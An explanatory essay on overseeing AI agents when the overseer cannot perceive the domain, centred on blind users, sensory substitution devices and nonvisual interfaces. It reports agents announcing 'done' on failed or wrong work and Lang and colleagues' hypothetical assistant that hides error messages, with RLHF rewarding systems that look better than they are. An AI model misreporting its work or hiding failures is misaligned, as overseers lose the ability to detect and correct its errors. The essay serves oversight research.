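# Overseeing AI When the Overseer Cannot Perceive the Domain

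## What it means to oversee a domain one cannot perceive

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system and steps in when something goes wrong. Often the person cannot watch the system work. They may be blind and the work may happen on a screen. The machinery may be far away and observable only through instruments, or the system may produce more work, or harder work, than anyone can follow. The problems the person can notice and correct then depend on which information reaches them and how.

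Suppose a blind person has a document open in Microsoft Word and asks a computer-use agent to add a footer with the page number centred. The agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software by reading the screen, clicking and typing. After a while, the user's screen reader (software that speaks the contents of a screen or sends them to a braille display) says "done". The user would hear the same word whether the page number was centred, at the left margin or missing.

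The request is a real one. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people a computer-use agent for three weeks of everyday desktop work. The agent marked the end of a task by generating the word "done". They describe one failure in which it inserted the page number but lost the centring, and another in which it wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins. Their software did let people review the agent's actions, so the example of a user who hears only one word is a simplification. It is a mild one, given that Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, counted 484 tasks that an earlier agent reported as completed for four blind and low-vision users, and the agent had done only 189 of them correctly. Newer models have overtaken the ones in both studies and probably fail less often, but when they do fail, a bare "done" is no more informative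 than it was.

The *overseer* is the person who must monitor a system and correct it when it goes wrong. The *domain* is the part of the world, physical, digital or abstract, in which the system acts, which in this case is the document. A *channel* is any route by which information about the domain or the system reaches the overseer. The spoken "done" is one channel, and a sighted colleague on the phone would be another. A *lossy proxy* is a signal, such as a summary, a log or a score, that stands in for the true state of the domain and leaves some of it out.

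An indicator can leave out information without being defective. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a car's speedometer, which measures speed more accurately than a driver's senses do. It leaves out the road, the weather and pedestrians, but the driver can see those through the windscreen. A report of "done" is a problem because it leaves out the thing the user asked for, which the user cannot see any other way.

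### Learning, judging and changing

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene when the risks call for it. They add that to intervene, people must be able to recognise that action is needed and have the control to take it. An overseer must therefore be able to learn the state of the domain, judge whether it is acceptable, and change what happens next.

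A person can have any of these without the others. The Word user knows what a centred page number is and could fix a crooked one in seconds, but has not noticed that it is crooked. A novice programmer can see every line of an agent's code but cannot tell whether the lines are right. Someone else may see the fault and understand it, but have no means of stopping it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises this last worry about emergency switches and rollbacks, which may achieve little once an agent has acted irreversibly. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that leaves people responsible for preventing harm but without the power to do so.

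*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a philosophical account, lists four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds to changing what happens next. Epistemic access, roughly knowing what one needs to know, covers both learning and judging. These two are worth separating because a better channel helps with learning but may not help with judging. Self-control and fitting intentions concern the overseer's condition and motives, which no channel supplies.

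Writers on governance make a different distinction, between oversight and control. For Manheim and Homewood, control means operational measures taken before or while a system runs to prevent failure, such as programmed limits or a person who must approve each step. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy, and aims at detection, repair and better incentives through audits, incident reports and appeals against automated decisions. They call the two together "supervision". Under these definitions, the Word user exercises control by halting the agent halfway and oversight by going back over the footer afterwards, all within a minute.

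The European Union's AI Act uses "human oversight" in the wide sense, which covers both. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the Act as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust the machine, and intervene or override it. According to the law firm VdA, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were postponed and now apply from 2 December 2027. The wide sense also suits the Word user. Whichever sense is used, Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as indispensable.

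### Three reasons for not perceiving a domain

The most familiar reason an overseer cannot perceive a domain is a missing sense. Word shows on the screen that text is centred, and a sighted colleague would see it at a glance. A screen reader delivers the same window as a sequence of words, although its designers laid it out in space. Other people can perceive the information without effort, so they can check whether a substitute channel is accurate.

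When the obstacle is distance, nobody can perceive the domain directly. The operator of a nuclear reactor does not look into the core, and a radiologist searching for a haemorrhage looks at a scan, not the brain. Both depend on instruments. It helps that somebody who understood the domain designed those instruments and could calibrate them against known cases.

The remaining reason an overseer cannot perceive a domain is that the work, though visible, is too complex or too long. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output risks overwhelming human reviewers well before AI produces work that experts could not understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes three quarters or more of their new code. The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who describes colleagues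 as rapidly increasing their dependence on the models "even to perceive the world".

An agent's overseer would have to follow its reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks, the values it passes to them, and its exchanges with other components. Mitchell and colleagues point out that all of this appears faster than a person can read. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a low-level command, and an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

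Even an overseer with access to the work may not perceive what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects but still felt confident, in some cases after misreading evidence of the defect. Practice may not solve this problem. Mitchell and colleagues revive an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about industrial automation, that operators lose skill and awareness as the machine does more of the work, so they are least prepared when they are needed.

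The reasons an overseer cannot perceive a domain block different abilities, which matters when choosing a remedy. A missing sense or distance makes it hard to learn the domain's state, while complexity mostly makes it hard to judge that state. Length limits both, because the overseer could learn and judge any one piece but cannot get through them all. Several of these reasons can apply at once, as when a blind programmer supervises a coding agent.

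### States and observations

A little notation covers all of these situations. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write *s* for the state of the domain. The overseer does not receive *s*. The overseer receives an observation *o*, and an observation function *O* fixes which observation each state produces:

o = O(s)

(If the channel is noisy, the function becomes a probability distribution over observations given the state.) Computer scientists call this condition partial observability. It causes problems because different states can produce the same *o*.

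In the footer case, suppose the page number is either present or absent and the footer is either centred or left-aligned, which gives four states. If the agent ends every attempt with "done", the user observes the same thing in all four. If the screen reader speaks the footer's text, the user learns whether the number is present but not how the footer is aligned. If the user also has a command that speaks the alignment setting, they can tell all four states apart.

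A channel sorts the possible states into groups that the overseer cannot tell apart. An overseer who knows how the channel works can reach the right verdict every time if and only if no group contains both acceptable and unacceptable states. The overseer therefore doesn't need to perceive everything, and the footer channels can leave out the typeface if the user doesn't care about it. But when a group does contain both kinds of state, neither closer attention nor a second overseer using the same channel can distinguish them. Manheim and Homewood similarly say that further human review can make up for reviewers' lapses, but not for a lack of the understanding needed to find a particular type of failure.

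When an observation is ambiguous, overseers fall back on their beliefs about what happened. Lang and colleagues imagine an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A log without errors might mean that the assistant left the system untouched, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the message. A user who assumes that a clean log means nothing went wrong will prefer a failure with a hidden error to the same failure with the error in the log.

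In one respect, the Word case is harder than the notation suggests. Lang and colleagues assume a fixed *O*, meaning that observations depend only on the state of the environment. They exclude systems that directly tell people how things went, such as an asset manager that assures its client of gains while the money shrinks. "Done" is such a message, and the agent can produce it whatever the footer looks like.

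### Training on human judgement

An overseer's verdict can do more than correct one document. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method of training a model towards outputs that people rate highly. In its simple form a person compares two outputs, or two records of an agent's behaviour, and picks the better. An algorithm fits a reward function to many such choices, and further training pushes the model towards high reward. The standard model of the person's choice, as Lang and colleagues give it, is

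P(first preferred to second) = σ(β(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two records, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and β expresses how reliably the person picks the better one. Equal records give even odds, and a wide gap gives near certainty. If people see the full state, enough comparisons fix the value of every record up to a constant, and training needs no more than that. If they see only observations they are comparing appearances, and Lang and colleagues prove conditions under which training then favours systems that look better than they are. A thumbs-up after "done", if it becomes training data, rewards whatever led to the word.

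Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided. Bodkin and colleagues quote two slightly different definitions. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making good use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The first definition concerns a shortage of human attention and the second a shortage of human ability. Proposed methods are usually protocols that let a weaker party supervise a stronger one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes three: debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim before a human judge; recursive reward modelling, which stacks learned evaluators with human judgement at the base; and process reward models, which score the intermediate steps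 of reasoning. It finds too little evidence to rank them for agents in real use, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Five answers

People give five answers to the question of which channels an overseer should have, and they tend to hold the one that their own trade has practised.

- Researchers in sensory substitution, who convert the signal of one sense into another (camera images into sound or touch, for example), would pass on the raw signal and let the overseer learn to perceive through it.
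- Designers of nonvisual interfaces, which let people use a machine through speech, sound, braille or touch, would show only what the task requires.
- Developers of AI assistants for blind people favour an intelligent describer, which can look at the domain on the overseer's behalf and answer questions about it.
- Some AI safety researchers want to read the system's internal states, its activations (the lists of numbers that a neural network computes between input and output), on the grounds that the system may hold information about the domain that no outside channel carries.
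- Software testers, and mathematicians who have computers check their proofs, would let the work go unwatched and check the result.

No established field joins these literatures. Gaube and colleagues call human oversight of AI an "emerging research field" and build their framework from computer science, human-computer interaction, philosophy, ethics, psychology, human factors and law, but not sensory substitution. The literatures do occasionally borrow from each other. For example, Kodandaram and colleagues take the idea of learned rewards from RLHF and suggest that agents for blind users should be rewarded for asking when a request is unclear, and for caution around actions that the user would find hard to verify or undo. But anyone who wants to compare the five answers mostly has to assemble the comparison from separate bodies of work, whose experiments have little in common. These experiments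 include blind volunteers learning to recognise shapes through the skin, screen-reader users editing documents, and judges deciding between two arguing models.

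## The case for converting the raw signal and learning to perceive it

A screen reader can tell a user how a footer is aligned because a programmer anticipated the question. Researchers in sensory substitution would pass on the raw signal instead, so that the overseer depends less on what programmers anticipated.

The case for converting the raw signal is strongest for errors that nobody expected. A summary's designer decides in advance which differences between states matter, and states that differ in other ways look the same in the summary. Suppose the agent centres the page number but prints it in white on a white page, or on top of a logo. A channel that carries only the footer's text and alignment would show a correct footer in both cases. An image of the page would show both faults even though nobody planned for them, and the user could return to it later with a new question.

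In exchange, the overseer has to interpret the signal. Defenders think people can learn to do this because brains already do it. Eagleman and Perrotta (2023) point out in *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* that the brain receives only electrical signals from the eyes, ears and skin, and they argue that it will work to decode any signal that reflects something relevant about the world. (Both have ties to Neosensory, which makes a vibrating wristband.) If they are right, a new channel needs little more than a reliable link to the domain and enough practice.

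### A camera wired to the skin

A sensory substitution device has three parts. A sensor, usually a camera, picks up the signal that the user cannot perceive. A coupling system converts that signal by a fixed rule, which is the same whatever the image shows. A stimulator, such as a grid of pins or a pair of headphones, delivers the result to a sense that works. The coupling system is a fixed part of the observation function *O* introduced earlier, so a user who has learned the rule can infer the scene from the sensation.

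The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita built the most famous of these devices with Carter Collins in the 1960s. Macpherson (2018), in *Sensory Substitution and Augmentation*, describes how it worked. A blind volunteer sat in an adapted dentist's chair with a 20-by-20 grid of vibrating pins in its back. A camera produced a black-and-white image, and each pin vibrated if the corresponding part of the image was white. A white disc on a black background produced a disc of vibration on the volunteer's back.

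During training, volunteers learned what was in front of the camera by touching it or by being told. After a few hours they could recognise a cup, a telephone or a toy horse, point to objects accurately, and judge their size and distance. After about thirty hours they could tell members of the laboratory staff apart. One reported, "That is Betty; she is wearing her hair down today," then described Betty's open mouth and moving hand.

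The back is a poor place for such a display. According to Macpherson, people can feel two pinpoints as separate when they are 36 to 75 millimetres apart on the back, 2 to 4 on a fingertip and about 1 on the tongue. Later versions therefore replaced the chair with a small plate of electrodes that rests on the tongue and leaves the hands free.

### Moving the camera

At first the camera stood on a tripod and the experimenters passed objects in front of it. Eagleman and Perrotta write that volunteers improved over days of this training, and improved further once they could point the camera themselves. Macpherson makes the stronger claim that people could not learn to use the device at all with a stationary camera. The two accounts conflict somewhat on whether people could learn without moving the camera, but movement is important in both.

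With practice, the volunteers stopped noticing the vibration unless they attended to it, and reported objects in front of them. When an experimenter zoomed the lens without warning, so that things seemed to rush forward, the volunteers jerked their heads and bodies backwards. They did this even when the pins were on their backs, so they were moving towards the vibration and away from the apparent object.

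Moving the camera would help users work out what is causing a sensation. A patch of vibration that slides across the skin could have many causes, but if it slides left by a matching amount every time the user turns the camera right, the most likely cause is a stationary object in the room. The philosopher Briscoe, in the volume Macpherson edited, explains the effect of movement as this kind of causal inference. Susan Hurley and Alva Noë go further with their "sensorimotor" theory, which holds that the character of an experience depends on how the input changes as the perceiver moves. On this theory, a device that reproduces enough of vision's patterns of change will produce something like seeing. It is still unclear whether users must move the camera themselves, or whether it might be enough for another person to move it, provided the user knows how it is moving.

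Controlling the sensor also lets an overseer change the observation function. If the overseer moves the camera, states that looked identical from the front may look different from the side. The overseer could not change the view this way when replaying screenshots that the agent took.

### Turning images into sound

The ear can carry images too. The vOICe (the capitals spell "Oh, I see"), which Peter Meijer published in 1992, converts a camera image into sound in the following steps:

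1. The software reduces the image to a grid of grey points, 176 across and 64 down in the default setting.
2. It scans the grid from left to right in about one second, while the sound travels from the left ear to the right.
3. It gives each row its own pitch, with high rows sounding high, so that each column becomes a chord.
4. It makes bright points loud and leaves black ones silent.
5. A click marks the start of the next scan.

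A line that slopes upwards becomes a rising note. A capital E becomes a burst of many pitches for the upright, followed by three steady notes for the arms. A backwards E becomes the three notes followed by the burst.

The footer would sound different in each of its states, without anyone having to write a command for reading out alignment. If the user magnified the bottom of the page and inverted the colours, a centred page number would sound halfway through the scan, a left-aligned one would sound near the start, and a missing one would make no sound.

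The signal is still not completely raw. The vOICe discards colour, so a red lamp and a green lamp of equal brightness sound the same, and an event that begins and ends between two scans may leave no trace. These omissions are design decisions, though cruder ones than those behind a written summary. Levy-Tzedek, Riemer and Amedi (2014), in *Color improves “visual” acuity via sound*, used a device that turns colour, as well as shape and position, into musical notes. They gave 13 blind and 10 blindfolded sighted people a letter to identify, and acuity improved when the letter had two colours instead of one.

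### How much detail gets through

Eye doctors measure acuity by showing a letter E that points up, down, left or right, and shrinking it until the patient can no longer tell which way it points. A score of 20/200 means a person must stand 20 feet away to make out what a normal eye makes out at 200 feet. The United States counts 20/200 as legal blindness, and the World Health Organization sets its threshold for blindness at 20/400. Several groups have given this test to people using substitution devices.

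| Device and users | Training | Pass mark | Acuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongue display, 12 × 12 points, blind and sighted | None, then 9 hours for two people | At or near 100% | 20/860, then 20/430 |
| Tongue display, 10 × 10 points, blind and sighted | A period of training | 70% | 20/8400 to 20/1800 |
| The vOICe, nine blind people | 32.5 to 101 hours | Over 60% | 20/600 to 20/200 |
| The vOICe, 26 blindfolded sighted beginners | None | 75% | Median 20/4682, best 20/1882 |
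| The vOICe, 17 of the same people two months later | The first test only | 75% | Median 20/2464, best 20/737 |

*‘Visual’ Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution* (Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi, 2012) reports an eye test of nine blind users. They had practised for two hours a week over several months on shapes, letters, faces, houses and everyday objects. The experimenters photographed an eye chart with a wide-angle webcam and converted each letter to sound. Each participant heard every size 16 times, without feedback or the ability to zoom in. Five of the nine did better than 20/400, which on acuity alone would move them out of the World Health Organization's category of blindness.

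In *How well do you see what you hear?*, Haigh, Brown and colleagues (2013) tested what people can do before any practice. Volunteers read an explanation of the conversion rule, put on a blindfold and headphones, and heard 12 letters at each size. They could ask for repeats and had to get nine right to move to the next size. All eventually passed the largest size, and those who came back two months later did better without practicing in between.

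The scores in the table are not directly comparable. The blind group had far more training, but they also had an easier pass mark and a finer grid, of 25,344 points. The pass mark alone makes a large difference. When Haigh and colleagues rescored the same answers from their second test with a pass mark of eight out of 12, the median improved from 20/2464 to 20/1308.

The tongue-display scores of 20/860 and 20/430 have a bigger problem, which is that they are better than the device should allow. To show which way an E points, a display needs at least two points across the letter's width. A normal eye can just read a letter that spans 5 minutes of arc (a twelfth of a degree). For a camera that takes in *F* degrees and a display *N* points wide, the best possible score is therefore 20 over

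20 × (2 × F / N) × 60 / 5

The tongue display had 12 points for a camera view of 54 degrees, or 4.5 degrees per point, which gives an acuity of 20/2160. A whole letter at 20/860 spans about 3.6 degrees, so it would have fitted inside a single point, which cannot show a direction. Haigh and colleagues suspect errors in the early results. Movement could explain part of the discrepancy, because a letter that drifts across the border between two points produces a sequence of intensities with finer detail than any one frame. They raise this possibility for live use of The vOICe, but their own volunteers, who were told to keep their heads as still as possible, did no better with a live camera than with stored sounds. A zoom lens would also raise the score, but it would give the user tunnel vision.

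The other results are within their limits. The 10 × 10 tongue display had a narrower, 29-degree view and a limit of 20/1392, and its best users reached 20/1800. For The vOICe with a 60-degree camera, Haigh and colleagues put the limit between 20/160 and 20/240, depending on whether a letter needs two points or three. The best blind user reached 20/200, and so had extracted nearly all the detail in the image.

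### Bits per second

Haigh and colleagues also quote older estimates of how much information each sense can take in. A fingertip can take in about 100 bits a second, the ear about 10,000 and the eye about 4.3 million.

The estimates do set a ceiling, since no coupling system can squeeze everything an eye receives through an ear. Even if every point in The vOICe's image were plain black or white, the default grid would send 11,264 bits a second, slightly more than the estimate for the ear. (Real images contain less information than that, because neighbouring points tend to be alike.)

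Estimates of a sense's capacity are a poor guide to how much a person will understand. The blind users in Striem-Amit and colleagues' study took about nine seconds over each letter. A choice among four directions conveys at most two bits, so they were extracting roughly a fifth of a bit per second, tens of thousands of times below the ear's supposed capacity. Their real limit may be higher, since nobody had asked them to hurry and the test could not reveal more than two bits per letter.

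The sense with the higher figure also does not always produce better performance. *A direct comparison of sound and vibration as sources of stimulation* (de Paz and Travieso, 2023) describes an experiment in which people explored an aerial map through either The vOICe or a tongue display and then walked to targets in the real space. The two groups performed about equally well. Using both devices at once did not improve performance, possibly because interpreting two codes together was too much work.

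For oversight, receiving the relevant bits matters more than total capacity. Whether the footer is centred is a single bit, which an overseer could easily receive through a fingertip. A raw signal lets the overseer decide which bits to look for, but at a fifth of a bit per second the search could take a long time.

### Reading or perceiving

Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, think the whole field has misdescribed what its users do. They think a trained user of The vOICe reads shapes rather than perceiving them through sound, much as a literate person gets from ink marks to words they already know from speech. Reading becomes fast and automatic, but it depends on a learned code and on prior knowledge of what the code refers to.

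They base this on the kind of learning involved and on its limits. People usually need explicit instruction, which ordinary perception does not require. Studies have not shown users following several objects at once, as sighted people can. Users recognise new objects more easily when the objects belong to a category from their training, which suggests that they rely on what they know about plants or bottles as well as on what they hear. This fits Haigh and colleagues' finding that 61% of beginners said they had to work out the answer deliberately after listening. Deroy and Auvray expect these limits to remain however good the hardware becomes.

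Readers often see "jugde" as "judge" because they recognise the whole word and supply the letters. Deroy and Auvray expect users of substitution devices to make the same kind of mistake, missing a small feature that is out of place when the overall pattern is familiar. This matters for oversight because many of the errors an overseer needs to catch are of this kind, such as a small mistake on a page that is otherwise right.

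Defenders of perception cite the backward jerk at the zooming lens, which seems too quick for a judgement. Macpherson answers that practised judgements may also be quick, and that identifying an object through a device takes full concentration and, at best, about ten seconds. Defenders also note that devices can reproduce visual illusions, including one in which equal lines look unequal. These illusions persist in users who know the truth, whereas a mere belief ought to give way to the evidence. Macpherson does not regard this as decisive, because a user might hold the stable and correct belief that the lines *appear* unequal.

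Users' own accounts differ. PF, a woman who lost her sight late and used The vOICe for years, described a moment at the kitchen sink when the flat image gained depth. Guarniero, a student of Bach-y-Rita's who was blind from birth, used the tactile device for three weeks. He reported that objects had a top and a bottom but no depth, and he had to infer which was in front. Macpherson suspects that both described their own experience accurately, and that experiences vary with a person's history of blindness, device, training and motivation. *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind*, a review that covers 11 substitution studies, concludes that people blind from birth can form spatial mental images through these devices, but that the result differs from vision.

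Brain imaging has not settled the matter either. The visual cortex becomes active when trained blind people use the devices, which seems to support perception. But when experimenters magnetically stimulated that area in people trained on the tongue display, four of the 13 blind participants felt something on the tongue.

An overseer can leave the philosophical question open, but needs to know whether users notice things they are not looking for. Acuity tests don't measure this, because participants know that an E is coming and only have to say which way it points. A more useful experiment would play familiar scenes with an occasional altered detail and count how many alterations users report unprompted. If Deroy and Auvray are right that using a device is like reading, users can still check carefully, just as proofreaders find "jugde" by slowing down and going letter by letter. But this checking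 will be slow, and users will need a reason to start it.

### Why few blind people use the devices

After half a century of development, sensory substitution devices are still not commonly used by blind people. Cost is not the main obstacle. In 2012, Striem-Amit and colleagues put the price of the equipment for The vOICe at about $200, and the software was free.

The devices work best in conditions that everyday life seldom provides. Macpherson notes that they need bright light and objects that stand out from the background, which is why laboratories often use dark objects on white. Real and Araujo (2019), in *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired*, report that the amount of data outdoors easily overloaded users of the original tactile system. The devices also occupy a sense that people need for other things. Headphones can mask traffic noise, and users can't eat or talk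 with an electrode plate on the tongue. Training takes tens of hours, and some users give up because they find the experience frustrating or emotionally flat.

Devices that don't convey images have sold poorly too. Real and Araujo cite an estimate that people had bought no more than 3,500 electronic travel aids by 1985, and those mostly just warned of obstacles. But the psychologist Jack Loomis and his colleagues argue that general-purpose substitutes for vision have failed, while devices built for one function have done better. De Paz and Travieso adopt this argument. Their own glove, which signals only the distance from finger and thumb to the nearest object, let blindfolded people grasp cylinders correctly 84% of the time.

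Most of this evidence is about moving through cluttered surroundings, where a cane already works well. An overseer's domain may suit these devices better, because a document on a screen is bright, still and high in contrast, much like the test images on which they do well. But a blind computer user already has a screen reader, which speaks text far faster than anyone could decipher it from soundscapes. For that user, the raw signal makes most sense as a supplement, for checking layout and following up on an occasional suspicion that something is wrong.

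### New senses and live data

Some researchers have tried to add a sense that humans never had, rather than replace a lost one. Adding a sense is closer to the situation of an overseer whose domain nobody can perceive directly. The best-known example is the feelSpace belt, which has 30 vibrating elements around the waist and activates whichever one faces magnetic north. In the study that Macpherson describes, four people wore the belt constantly for six weeks and became better than a comparison group at certain navigation tasks. Two of the four also reported a new awareness of space, such as an intuitive sense of where home or the office lay.

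Eagleman and Perrotta would extend the idea to supervising machines and patients through the skin. They describe a tactile display that gives pilots the turn rate, climb angle and flight-control warnings, and a wristband under development in their laboratory that lets doctors feel a patient's temperature, blood oxygen and heart rate. They do not compare either device with ordinary instruments, so their account does not show that a doctor would notice a deteriorating patient sooner with the wristband than with a monitor.

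There is controlled evidence for a more modest kind of supervision, that of one's own body. Some devices measure how far a person is tilting and signal it on the tongue or the wrist, so that the person can notice the tilt and correct their posture. Eagleman and Perrotta cite a systematic review of nine randomised trials in which devices of this general type improved the balance of neurological patients. But the signal can be very simple, with one or two quantities and an obvious remedy, so we can infer little from this success about whether people could supervise a stream of hundreds of quantities.

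In another of their trials, which they have not published, a blind man wore a vest that vibrated to indicate nearby people, obstacles and the quickest way to a conference room. He could use it at once, with nothing to learn, because a computer had already tracked every moving object and worked out the route. The vest gave him conclusions rather than a raw signal.

Learning to use a raw signal requires another way to find out what it means. Bach-y-Rita's volunteers could reach out and feel the cup, and a wearer of the belt can look at a compass. Macpherson suspects that substitution works only for properties such as shape, size and position, which other senses already convey, unless the user can draw on memories of the missing sense. Someone who felt a stream of blood-pressure readings could at least check it against a monitor. Someone who felt a stream of an AI system's activations could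 practise for as long as they liked, but would first need somebody who could say what each pattern stood for.

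## The case for showing only what the task requires

Interface designers would decide what each signal means before it reaches the overseer. They and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, ask which decisions a person has to make, identify the few variables those decisions depend on, and build a channel that carries little else. For the Word user, the channel might carry a single spoken phrase, "page number, centred".

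The footer example showed that an overseer can do without distinctions that don't affect the verdict. Including them anyway takes up attention. Real and Araujo describe how designers of aids for blind walkers learned this from failures. Leslie Kay's early sonar devices made ultrasonic echoes audible so that people could recognise objects by ear. Some could pick out poles and vegetation, but the amount of sound overloaded them, regardless of how much the ear can handle in theory, and designers responded by narrowing the beam. A later system measured distances with a pair of cameras and passed them to the fingers as electrical pulses, as if the wearer had ten proximity sensors. People used it intuitively and with fairly little mental effort.

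### From a page to a sequence

The screen reader is the narrow channel that blind computer users know best. Most windows and web pages have an underlying tree of elements, which records whether each one is a heading, a button, a table cell or something else. The screen reader works through this tree in order and speaks each element's text, its type and sometimes its state, as in "checkbox, not ticked". Experienced users usually jump between headings, call up a list of links, or move around a table cell by cell rather than listen from top to bottom.

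The tree omits much of the layout. Listeners learn about position, size, colour and spacing only if the page's author also recorded them as structure, or if they have a command that asks for them. In *Eyes-Free Interaction with Aural User Interfaces*, Rohani Ghahari identifies the web's non-linear structure as the central difficulty in designing for listening, and proposes rebuilding websites as "playlists", so that a person plans the sequence instead of letting the layout determine it.

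Suppose an agent fills in an invoice with 40 rows and six columns. On the screen, each price sits directly above the next, but reading row by row puts five other cells between them. A sighted person may notice at a glance that one price has an extra digit, because it sticks out of the column. At one second per cell, a listener needs four minutes to hear all 240 cells and has to compare the prices from memory. If the listener already suspects the prices, they can move down that one column in 40 seconds. Turning a page into a sequence therefore adds little effort to a check the user has already thought of, but makes them much less likely to notice something odd that they weren't looking for.

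A screen reader also presents only one position in the sequence at a time. If the agent triggers a warning in a corner of the screen, the user may hear nothing unless a programmer marked the warning to be announced. Occasionally the user hears something a sighted reviewer would miss, such as a sentence hidden in white text on a white page, which a screen reader reads like any other text.

### Monitoring by ear

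Speech is a poor way to follow something that changes continuously, because it takes time and demands attention. Sonification, the rendering of data as sound, can work better. The most familiar example is the pulse oximeter, a sensor that usually clips to a patient's finger and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. *Are Anesthesiology Providers Good Guessers?* (2019) explains that the rhythm of the oximeter's tones follows the heartbeat and their pitch follows the saturation. An anaesthetist can hear both while looking at something else.

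*Pulse Oximetry*, a 2026 review, cites simulation studies that compared tones whose pitch varies with the patient's oxygen level with tones of fixed pitch. Anaesthetists who heard the variable pitch detected low oxygen faster and intervened earlier. Both kinds of tone conveyed the pulse, so the advantage presumably came from the added information about oxygen. However, a simulated patient is easier to study than a real one in a noisy operating theatre, and participants in a simulation probably expect something to go wrong.

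Saturation is a good variable to choose because the anaesthetist's decisions depend on it. According to the same review, a saturation of 95% corresponds to an oxygen pressure in the blood of about 80 millimetres of mercury, and 90% to about 60, so that five-point fall means the pressure has dropped by a quarter. How fast the pitch falls also gives a clue to the cause. A sudden fall suggests a disconnected breathing circuit or a spasm of the larynx, and a gradual one suggests that part of the lung has collapsed. The tone doesn't distinguish between causes that produce the same kind of fall, so the anaesthetist still has to investigate.

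A tone that sounds with every heartbeat also makes equipment failure easier to notice, because if it stops, somebody will check both the patient and the sensor. An alarm that sounds only in an emergency is silent both when all is well and when it is broken.

Designers still have to decide how finely the sound should divide the variable. *ST Elevation Sonification of a 12-Lead ECG* (2025) describes this choice for a heart monitor that lets ambulance crews hear a change in the heart's electrical trace indicating one type of heart attack. Three levels of pitch were too coarse, while continuous pitch and semitone steps varied too much to follow with reasonable effort. Clinicians preferred five levels, which convey at most 2.3 bits per reading. They also found a dissonant version compelling, because an ugly sound makes people want to act. The designers still chose a more pleasant version, because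 a crew several minutes from the hospital would have to listen to the dissonance without being able to do anything about it. These choices rest on clinicians' preferences, which may differ from what helps them detect a heart attack.

### Telling a driver what is there, or what to do

The oximeter leaves the decision to the anaesthetist. Designers can narrow a channel further by having a computer make the decision and send the person only the result. The Blind Driver Challenge shows what the person gains and loses.

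The National Federation of the Blind launched the challenge in 2004, to encourage universities and companies to develop a car that a blind person could drive. Virginia Tech took it up and at first planned a car that would drive itself to a destination that the blind occupant chose. The Federation wanted blind people to do the driving. D'Angio (2012), in *Adaptive and Passive Non-Visual Driver Assistance Technologies for the Blind Driver Challenge*, describes the system that eventually resulted:

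1. Sensors detect the road and any obstacles.
2. Planning software chooses a safe path and speed.
3. A second program compares the planned steering angle and speed with the actual ones.
4. Vibrating gloves and a vibrating seat signal the difference to the driver.
5. The driver corrects the steering or speed, and the planner starts again from the car's new position.

A buzz on the left hand means "steer left". A buzz on the index finger means a small correction, and one on the little finger means a large one. These cues carry very little information, yet drivers using earlier prototypes became overloaded when they had to follow both steering and speed cues, though they coped well with either kind alone.

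The final version worked well for at least one person. A blind driver completed a 1.1-mile track with obstacles and never left the 18-foot lane, averaging 1.76 feet from its centre. The organisers had selected this driver from five candidates, and D'Angio presents these runs because they best demonstrate the system. In January 2011, Mark Riccobono drove the car around part of the Daytona International Speedway. *Driving Blind At Daytona* (Brown, 2011) reports that the team threw cardboard boxes out of a van in front of him, so that nobody could suspect he had rehearsed the route, and that he hit none of them.

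In *Promises Kept, New Promises Made* (2011), a speech to the Federation, project leader Dennis Hong said that critics of this division of labour thought the blind driver was only doing the job that motors do in a self-driving car. *Considerations for the Development of Non-Visual Interfaces for Driving Applications* (2012), a thesis from the same laboratory, similarly describes the instructed driver as an "input/output device". Hong replied to the critics that Riccobono had also listened to the tyres, felt the car accelerate and turn, and used his own judgement.

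The reply is fair, but the independence it describes comes from the driver's other senses, not from the gloves. Suppose the planner steers for a narrow gap on the left when there is a wide one on the right. The driver feels a buzz on the left hand, just as they would if left were the only way through. They can refuse to turn, but they would be guessing. The gloves convey π(*s*), the action that the planner's rule π chooses in state *s*. Many states lead to the same action, so someone who receives only the action can't judge whether it suits the state. A cue that informs conveys something about *s* itself, such as the width of each gap. The driver can then choose an action, compare it with the planner's, and have a reason to disagree.

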